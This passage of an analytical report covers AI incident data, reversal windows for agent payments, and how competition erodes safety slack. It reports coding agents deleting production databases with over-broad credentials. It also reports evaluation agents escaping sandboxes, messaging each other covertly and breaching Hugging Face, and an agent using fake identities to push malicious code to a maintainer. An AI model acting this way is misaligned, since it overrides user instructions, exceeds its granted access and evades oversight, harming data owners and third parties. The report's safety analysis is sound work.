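Much of the legal total follows from one of Perez's coding rules. He told the models to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the law mainly lacked a duty to take the material down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, on the ground that no one can reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice.

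The figures for agents rest on few cases, and most of those agents were vehicles or robots. Perez defined an agent as a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agent incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents.

Somebody stopped the system in 32 percent of the 120 agent incidents, compared with 18 percent of incidents involving systems that only return an output. In 35 of the 82 agent incidents without a stop, the means or the authority to stop the system was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez put many unclear cases in the second group by rule, which may inflate it. Even so, better alarms and clearer instructions about when to act on them seem likely to help at least as much as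 new off switches.

The coding was also uneven. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake. The overall result is more reliable than the details. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83 percent had no stop.

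Reporting bias is harder to correct. The database holds incidents that became public, and an agent switched off before it does damage rarely makes the news. The true share of AI failures that someone stops is therefore probably higher than 20 percent, but nobody knows by how much. The May 2026 snapshot also predates that summer's incidents with software agents, so individual cases are a better guide to what buffers did in those incidents.

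### Deleted databases

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live company database while the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still write to the database, so the freeze worked only as an instruction.

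In a similar incident in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the same command also removed the backups attached to the database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. No operator could have stepped in that quickly, so recovery depended on whether someone could reverse the deletion.

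Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, already had a 48-hour reversal window for databases deleted through its website. But the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send its command through an older interface meant for programs, where deletion took effect at once, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The token also gave it the widest permissions Railway offers, far more than the work needed.

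Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, according to Tom's Hardware. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that Crane began rebuilding his records from payment data, calendars and e-mails. Railway then restored the data. It keeps its own off-site backups in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who have not asked for any. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy the company used, but it was most likely the off-site one, because the agent could not reach it.

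If so, a buffer designed for broken disks and fires protected against an agent's deletion, while the buffer designed for mistaken deletions did not apply. The recovery was also partly luck, because neither Crane nor, at first, Railway's staff seem to have known that the data could be recovered, so nobody could have planned on it.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and to backups. Abdelwahab described the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Two days is ample for a live database, because customers notice its loss within minutes, but it would not protect an archive that someone opens once a month.

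### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for help with their test. According to Perez, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack.

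OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

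The first real interruption was an accident. By July 4 the agents had generated so much activity that the shared service failed, and OpenAI's security team unintentionally wiped the message board when they rebuilt it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know how important the board was. They resumed the evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to exchange messages. The outage had given OpenAI's engineers time to find out what the agents had been doing, but they used it only to repair the service.

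Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion on the afternoon of July 13 by cutting off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents had taken roughly 17,600 actions since early on July 9, an average of fewer than three a minute, although they did most of the work in a single day. At that average rate, stopping them within an hour of the first action would have limited them to about 160 actions.

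Hugging Face had built the defenses for this purpose. A detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts linked several suspicious signals, and staff then removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. But the agents had already spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company later changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", so slow alerts had presumably delayed its response.

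Safeguards at other companies also hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to use AI to analyze the attackers' log. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to a freely downloadable model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They had improvised this fallback, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

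A target such as Hugging Face can protect only its own systems, while only whoever runs the agents or supplies their computers can stop them from attacking others. From July 13 to July 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An OpenAI alert on July 19 led staff to start shutting down the evaluation runs, more than three weeks after the earlier alert that on-call staff had judged harmless. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned the two incidents were the same one only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

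The damage was small compared with the access the agents had. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. According to the account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected to their test. By then the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, so mainly their narrow focus on the test kept them away from other customers' data. No one had designed that limit, and agents with a different task might have had no reason to stay within it.

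### Malicious code and the maintainer who refused it

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, a similar failure began at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute ran agents on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters switched off, took the other two.

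AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But CyberScoop reported that the activity had run from Saturday, July 25, to Tuesday, July 28, when staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems. As at Hugging Face and OpenAI, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to stop, and a faster off switch would not have shortened that period.

In the worst of the 19 actions, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it, according to an AISI statement quoted by Pinsent Masons. All the attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison.

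The maintainer's review was a buffer designed for nearly this purpose. Open-source projects check outside contributions because they often know little about the people who send them. But AISI had not arranged the review, so its incident ended harmlessly only because a maintainer who did not know about the test was careful. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch such code. If a reviewer catches 95 of every 100 malicious changes, an average of one in every 20 that an agent submits will get through. Agents can write submissions far faster than a maintainer can read them, so review protects a project only if something also limits how many arrive.

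## Settlement lags, chargebacks and reversal windows for payments by AI agents

After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company recovered its records because the hosting firm had a copy that the agent apparently could not reach. A payment cannot be restored from a backup, because the money is in someone else's account. Getting it back depends on who has the right to reverse the payment and for how long.

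### Authorizing, clearing and settling

A card payment starts with authorization, when the customer's bank approves the payment and places a hold on the money. No money has moved yet, so the merchant can cancel the sale and the bank releases the hold. Clearing usually follows within a day or two. The merchant's bank sends the final amount through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. At settlement, the banks pay each other.

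After settlement nobody can cancel the payment, but the merchant can refund it. The customer can also ask the card's issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which then collects it from the merchant. Card payments have a settlement lag of a few days and a reversal window of several months. Instant payment systems complete all three stages within seconds and give the payer no way to reverse the payment.

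### Fifty payments over a weekend

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to pay a hotel 50 room deposits of $200 for a family reunion. The agent has the wrong payee on file. Between Saturday morning and Sunday night it sends all 50 payments, $10,000 in total, to another business. The customer finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Payment system | Who can return the money | Deadline | How much comes back |
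|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The merchant, or the card issuer through a chargeback | 60 days after the first statement | Up to $10,000 |
| Ordinary US bank transfer | The sending bank | Until the bank sends it, then five banking days after settlement | What the recipient has not yet withdrawn |
| Instant payment | The recipient | None | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees |
| Stablecoin | The recipient | None | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees |

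The credit card offers the best protection because the customer can dispute a payment without the payee's consent. US rules let a consumer dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The issuer then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. In practice the merchant bears the loss. But if the agent paid a hotel with a similar name, and that hotel did hold 50 rooms, the hotel delivered what the agent ordered and could contest the dispute.

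Ordinary American bank transfers go through the Automated Clearing House, which handles payments in batches and settles them only on business days. The weekend therefore gives the customer time to request a cancellation, because on Monday morning the bank can still cancel any payment it has not sent. After settlement, the bank can try to reverse a payment that went to the wrong recipient, but it can recover only the money that is still there. If the recipient has already spent $4,000 of a $10,000 payment, at most $6,000 comes back.

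Instant payments run all weekend, so the last $200 is gone by Sunday night. The customer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but that bank can refuse. The customer could also sue, since people generally have no right to keep money they received by mistake, but a lawsuit can take months. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A stablecoin transfer becomes final when the blockchain, a shared public ledger, confirms it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, usually at the request of the police or a court, but freezing does not return them.

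A spending limit would help with all four systems if it applies to total spending. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the agent would have sent $2,000 over the weekend instead of $10,000. A cap of $250 on each payment would not have stopped any of the payments.

### Why a thief can cost the customer less

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main rule, Regulation E, limit what consumers lose to unauthorized debit card payments, bank transfers and instant payments. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes the limits. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who reports later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement showing a theft, loses at most $500. After that, the customer has no protection against thefts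 that happen between the end of the 60 days and the report, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

Suppose a thief with a stolen debit card made the same 50 payments, and the customer learned of the theft on Saturday. If the bank is closed at weekends, the two business days for reporting it are Monday and Tuesday. A customer who calls by Tuesday night loses $50, and the bank covers the other $9,950. A customer who waits until Friday loses no more, because liability rises above $50, up to the $500 limit, only for transfers made after the second business day, and the thief stopped on Sunday.

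The customer whose own agent made the payments gets nothing back from the bank. Under the US regulation, as published on eCFR, a transfer is not "unauthorized" if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. Goodwin explains that this applies even if the agent did something the consumer never intended.

The exclusion ends once the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. If the customer notices on Sunday after 30 payments and tells the bank immediately, the remaining 20 payments become unauthorized, and the bank becomes responsible for most or all of that $4,000. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a notice counts even outside business hours, but banks do not have to staff their phone lines around the clock. An agent can therefore keep spending over a weekend while the customer tries to reach the bank.

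The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the company that supplies an agent qualifies but the software does not. If customers run an agent on their own computers, its payments would probably count as the customers' own. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, notes that regulators have not yet said how the test of authority applies to AI agents. It also reports that, as of November 2026, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents.

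Businesses have less protection. State laws on commercial payments let a bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even when a thief sent the payment, according to Goodwin.

### The settlement lag as a source of risk

A reversal window protects the payer but leaves the payee unsure of keeping the money. A hotel guest, for example, may dispute a credit card payment months after making it. Settlement lags in securities markets create a similar exposure, called counterparty risk, which is the risk that the other side of a deal fails before completing it.

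Suppose an investor sells 100 shares at $50 on Monday, for settlement on Wednesday. The buyer goes bankrupt on Tuesday, and by then the price has fallen to $45. The investor has to find another buyer and loses $500. To prevent such losses from spreading, a clearing house buys from every seller and sells to every buyer. It requires its members, mostly brokers, to deposit collateral in case one of them fails.

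In January 2021, rapid price changes in GameStop, a video game retailer popular with small investors, led the American clearing house to demand much more collateral than usual. Several brokers restricted customers' purchases as a result. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, cited the episode in *Time is Money. Time is Risk* (2024), a speech to the European Commission, to argue that a longer settlement lag means more risk. A price typically moves about √2 times as far in two days as in one, so cutting the lag from two days to one should reduce the collateral by 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent.

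The United States made that change on May 28, 2024. DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), co-written by the company that runs the clearing house, says that the collateral fund then averaged $9.8 billion, down 23 percent from $12.8 billion over the previous three months. Compared with the previous month alone, the fall was 20 percent. These are simple averages, and the fund also depends on trading volume and price swings, so the shorter lag may not explain the whole fall.

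A shorter lag also leaves less time to correct mistakes in the details of a trade. DTCC found that about 2 percent of trades at the clearing house still failed to settle on time, the same as before, although the SEC (2024) had warned that the share might rise for a while. Firms also confirmed more trades on the day they made them. Custodians and investment managers who confirm trades themselves met the evening deadline for 88 percent of trades in July, up from 51 percent in January.

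The EU will move to next-day settlement on October 11, 2027, and firms face a first regulatory deadline for matching trade details on December 7, 2026, according to ESMA (2026). Market participants have warned that the change could leave only two core business hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement, according to the Council of the EU. The UK announced in 2024 that it would move to next-day settlement by the end of 2027.

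DTCC opposes moving the whole market to same-day settlement, which it says would require rebuilding much of the system. Settling each trade instantly would also remove the benefit of netting, because brokers would need cash for each purchase as it happened. A broker that buys 1,000 shares and sells 900 of the same stock during the day now settles only the difference of 100 shares.

A securities sale binds the investors on both sides from the moment of the trade, and the settlement lag only gives their firms time to prepare the transfer. Regulators could therefore shorten the lag without taking away anyone's right to cancel. With payments, however, a bank customer may be able to stop a transfer until the bank sends it, so making the transfer instant also removes the customer's chance to stop it.

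### Refunds and fraud in the UK

The UK has kept Faster Payments, its main system for bank transfers, close to instant. Since October 2024, it has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorized push payment scams, in which a criminal persuades someone to send money to the wrong account. The refund covers up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half.

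Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator made the rule and commissioned the study.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Total losses were about 21 percent lower, or £73 million a year. The PSR (2026) gives a higher refund rate, 88 percent, because it counts only losses that the rule covers.

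Refunding a victim does not reverse the payment. Sending firms recovered only 16 percent of the value of the claims that qualified for refunds, so the criminal usually kept the money and the loss moved from the customer to the firms. The fall in losses must have come from stopping payments beforehand. Firms told Frontier that the rule had pushed them to monitor transactions more closely, warn customers and hold suspicious payments. One firm that did all three had about half the losses it had forecast. Since firms introduced these measures together, the study cannot show how much the holds contributed.

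The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to compare against. It pointed out that the firms with the worst records improved most. Fraud rates on incoming payments fell by 52 to 94 percent at the five worst firms, and by at most 23 percent at the five best. That fits the view that the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose from paying refunds. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, just as share prices tend to calm down after a burst of trading whether or not there is a halt. Frontier also noted that some firms may have been catching up with better-run rivals.

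Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses on scam payments sent abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net fall in losses was about £34 million a year, less than the £44 to £56 million that firms spent each year on extra prevention and administration. Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the rule an "expensive refund mechanism". Frontier thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because criminals now use AI, which would make the benefit larger. Its data also exclude scams that victims took more than six months to report, including many investment scams.

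Refunds could also make customers careless, just as better brakes made Perrow's truck drivers go faster. Frontier found no sign of this, but only 24 percent of consumers knew the rule existed, so the rule could hardly have changed how most people behaved.

The rule would not return the $10,000 that the agent sent by mistake, because nobody had deceived the customer. Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name a payer enters with the name on the account, might have caught the error before the first payment if the agent had been required to stop when the names did not match.

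### Payment schemes for AI agents

Card networks and technology companies began offering payment arrangements for AI agents in the autumn of 2025. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from an American banking trade group, lists launches by Mastercard, Google, Visa and Stripe in September and October, and an agreement between OpenAI and PayPal.

Under Visa's rules, a company that lets agents make payments must register with the network, verify the customer's instructions, enforce limits that match what the customer delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin adds that following these rules will probably protect the company from network fines, but that customers can still sue it if an agent exceeds its instructions.

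Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed digital records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records what the customer asked for, and a Cart Mandate records the particular purchase. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that the signatures tie the purchase to the customer's instructions, which makes it harder for an attacker to change an agent's orders. If the mandate named a specific hotel, a payment to another business would fail the check. But if the customer had asked only for 50 rooms with deposits of up to $200 each, all 50 payments could pass. The signed record would then make it harder for the customer to claim that the agent had acted without permission.

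American Express has gone further on disputes, promising in 2026 to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, an article by the technology company Evotek.

Stablecoin schemes are cheaper to use but offer less protection by default. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a program pay for a web service with stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. These payments cannot be charged back. The same year, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published a design in which software holds a payment while an arbiter settles any dispute. This adds a reversal window, but only for payments that use the design.

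The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for the lowest price may choose these newer systems. Card networks charge merchants a fee that helps pay for chargebacks and fraud protection, so an agent that avoids the fee may also give up the customer's right to dispute the payment. The association's members earn money from card payments, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

### Who pays when an authorized agent makes a mistake

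Goodwin considers liability largely settled between customers and their banks. Customers who give an agent their credentials are responsible for the resulting payments, unless they have withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. It is much less clear whether they can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Courts would have to decide each case based on the customer's request, the agent's interpretation of it and the records.

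Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The booking meets every condition the customer set, but the customer could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition too. Asking the customer to approve every purchase would prevent most such disputes, but it would make the agent less useful.

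Merchants bear much of the cost of credit card disputes, some of which come from customers who dislike what the agent chose. Large merchants can pass this risk by contract to the company that provides the agent, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. The card networks' new frameworks have not resolved who bears a disputed loss. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article by the payment company Worldpay, says the question remains largely undecided.

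In the hotel example, the agent's provider would be a natural target for a claim if the agent had picked the wrong payee, but would have a strong defense if the customer had typed the wrong name. Goodwin recommends asking for confirmation before payments to unusual merchants or for unusual amounts. An agent could also make one payment to a new payee and wait until the customer confirms that it arrived before sending the other 49, much like a staged software release. This would have limited the loss to $200.

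### Escrow and underwriting

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to decide in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that sets out the task, how to check the result, and the deadlines for claims and disputes.

For a task such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until somebody has checked the work, and the customer gets it back if the agent delivers nothing. Escrow is a reversal window that the parties create themselves, independent of the payment system. The customer could even pay in stablecoins, because the provider cannot touch the money before the check.

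Holding the fee in escrow does not protect customers when an agent has to handle their own money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of an agent that should convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on a risky bet. For such tasks, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, who charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer if the agent fails in a way the contract covers. The underwriter may also require the provider to put up collateral.

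Suppose one such task in 200 loses the whole $10,000. The expected loss is $50 a task, so the underwriter would charge somewhat more than that. If the provider posts $2,000 in collateral that the underwriter keeps after a failure, the expected loss falls to $40.

This calculation works only if the failures are mostly independent. An underwriter that insures 1,000 such tasks for $60 each collects $60,000 and expects about five failures, which cost $40,000 after collateral. But if a faulty update makes all 1,000 agents fail on the same day, the underwriter owes $8 million after collateral. A reserve sized for independent failures would be far too small, as power reserves were in Texas when the cold disabled many power stations at once.

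Hua and colleagues left the pricing of risk to others. They tested their settlement rules in a simulation using risk levels they supplied themselves, so the results cannot show what cover would cost for real agents. They told Lichtenberg that accurate pricing would be the main obstacle. Some of them work for companies that build payment systems for agents and could profit from the standard.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that technical standards could help insurers judge agents, because a certificate would show which safety controls a provider has in place. But an insurer could refuse a claim if the provider had let its certificate lapse, as already happens with cyber insurance. A customer relying on the insurance might learn of the lapse only after the money was gone.

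## How competition and the search for efficiency remove slack

Slack is capacity, time or staff beyond what normal operation needs. It costs money every day but helps only on the rare day when something fails, so people under pressure to save money or effort have a constant reason to trim it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how this trimming can lead to accidents without anyone deciding to take a risk.

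### The drift towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured everyday work as moving around in a space with three edges. The organization runs out of money if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers steer away from the financial edge by demanding efficiency, and workers steer away from the workload edge by finding easier methods. Both pressures push work towards the safety edge. Small daily variations in how people work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules, help them find these easier methods.

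One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's load, passenger numbers, timetable and crew routines, each trying to keep costs down in their own department. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used. Rasmussen saw Bhopal and Chernobyl as results of the same gradual loss of safety margin, whereas Perrow had blamed them on large mistakes.

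The drift is hard to notice because a system with several layers of protection keeps working after it loses one. Suppose a company makes 1,000 software changes a month, one of which is seriously harmful, and two reviewers each independently catch 90 percent of harmful changes. A harmful change gets past both reviewers about once every 100 months. If the company drops one reviewer, that rises to about once every ten months. The company will still probably see no failure in the next six months, while the saved salary appears in the first month's accounts.

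Like Perrow, Rasmussen thought people use up a wider safety margin, as when ships with radar sail faster in fog. He warned that this can leave a system more dangerous than before if the design that widens the margin also makes loss of control more sudden. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practice near it, because large margins "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". This is a serious objection to relying on buffers, but his alternative works only when people have time to react. An operator watching an AI agent make 50 changes a minute may see that it is near the limit but be unable to stop it in time.

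Rasmussen's evidence came mostly from accident investigations, which leave out organizations that trimmed their margins and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that his account is consistent, but not how often real organizations behave this way.

### The race for trading speed

The E-mini futures contract and SPY, an exchange-traded fund, both follow the S&P 500, so their prices move together from minute to minute, but over a single millisecond one moves before the other. When the futures price rises first, a program can sell the futures, buy the fund before its price catches up, and keep the difference.

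Arbitrage opportunities between S&P 500 futures and an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to research by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, summarized in the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. The profit from each opportunity stayed the same, even as firms paid for faster equipment to compete for it. All of them would have saved money by stopping together, but any firm that stopped alone would have lost its share to the others.

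The race for speed left a firm's own software less time to check an order before sending it. A one-millisecond check used up about 1 percent of the typical opportunity in 2005 and 14 percent in 2011. People were already too slow to make these decisions in 2005, when the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds.

In 2015 Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only when news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, about one time in a hundred. Otherwise, all the firms' orders would arrive in time, and the best price would win.

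In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers. They expected batching to make brief crashes less likely because more orders would be waiting to absorb a sudden sale, but they did not test this on an exchange that had switched to batching. The overloaded computers in New York in 1987 support their point that computers have limited speed.

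Speed bumps, which briefly delay orders, are a milder remedy. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. An equal delay alone would still leave the fastest trader first, so IEX uses the time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can trade against them at an outdated price. Studies of a speed bump at one exchange cannot show what would happen if every exchange had one, because traders who dislike the delay can go elsewhere.

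### Paying for power stations that seldom run

Competition affects power reserves through the price of electricity. Suppose a power station that runs only during peak demand costs $80,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity, whether it runs or not, and $100 in fuel for each megawatt-hour it produces. If it runs for 20 hours a year, it needs a price of $4,100 per megawatt-hour to break even. If regulators cap the price at $2,000 to protect customers, it earns only $38,000 per megawatt after fuel, $42,000 less than its fixed cost. Its owner will probably close it. Economists call this shortfall "missing money".

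Competing electricity suppliers have little reason to pay for extra reserve. When a grid runs short, operators cut off customers by district, so customers whose supplier paid for reserve lose power along with neighbors whose supplier did not.

One solution is to let prices rise very high during shortages. Texas relies mainly on this method and pays generators for the energy they sell. High prices can cover a plant's costs on average, but its owner may go several mild years without a shortage. PJM also holds auctions that pay power stations in advance for being available. In the example, $42,000 a year per megawatt would keep the plant open and give the owner a steadier income. If regulators overestimate demand, however, customers pay for plants they don't need.

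Texas had enough power stations on paper in February 2021, but the cold stopped many of them from running. The resulting outages are therefore a poor example of the missing-money problem, though they are often blamed on the state's market. Capacity payments might have funded more of the same plants, and would have helped only if plants had to run in the cold to receive them. Protecting equipment against rare cold is also a form of slack, and an owner who expects mild winters gains little from paying for it.

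### Code review under a mandate to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

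The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their study, He and colleagues attributed a rise of about 46 percent to AI by comparing developers before and after they started using it, with coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a control for other trends. However, developers chose when and how much to use AI. The mandate itself had little direct effect.

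The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 afterward. People reviewed roughly 210 of these, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment doubled. The company's target counted merged changes, so it measured the faster output but not the thinner review.

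The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that some of the lost review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers made up for it. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and outages, and that developers may have labeled mainly safer changes as AI-written. In Rasmussen's account, the figures would also stay good for some time after a defense weakened.

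*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review declined less uniformly in the public AI projects of 224 organizations on GitHub, a code-hosting site. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These contributors therefore already received less review than others before they had agents.

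### Skills and fallbacks

An organization can also lose its fallback, its way to keep an essential service running while the AI is stopped. By April 2026, about 90 percent of pull requests at the company in the mandate study were labeled as AI-written. If the company had to switch off its AI coding tools, its developers would have to write by hand the code they now produce with AI, or the company would have to accept less output. Staff who remember how to work without AI may also leave, and new staff may never learn.

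The evidence that people lose these skills is weaker than the evidence on review. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying steadily on AI can weaken developers' ability to evaluate and debug code, and that AI-generated code can reduce their understanding of their own systems. Their own data measure output and review, not how well the developers would manage without AI. They also mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. A company that does this loses some of the people most used to working without these tools, though one example does not show how common the practice is.

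A company could measure how well it can work without AI by having a team do so for a day every few months and recording how much it finishes. But the drill itself would be easy to cut, because the company would immediately see the lost output and not the benefit.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Competition can also weaken a commitment to pause before anyone has used it. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023. As late as the 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

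The company dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its main reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

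Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a separate post. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had shifted their focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably more than any single company could achieve.

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The policy therefore does not promise a delay in a close race against less careful competitors, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest.

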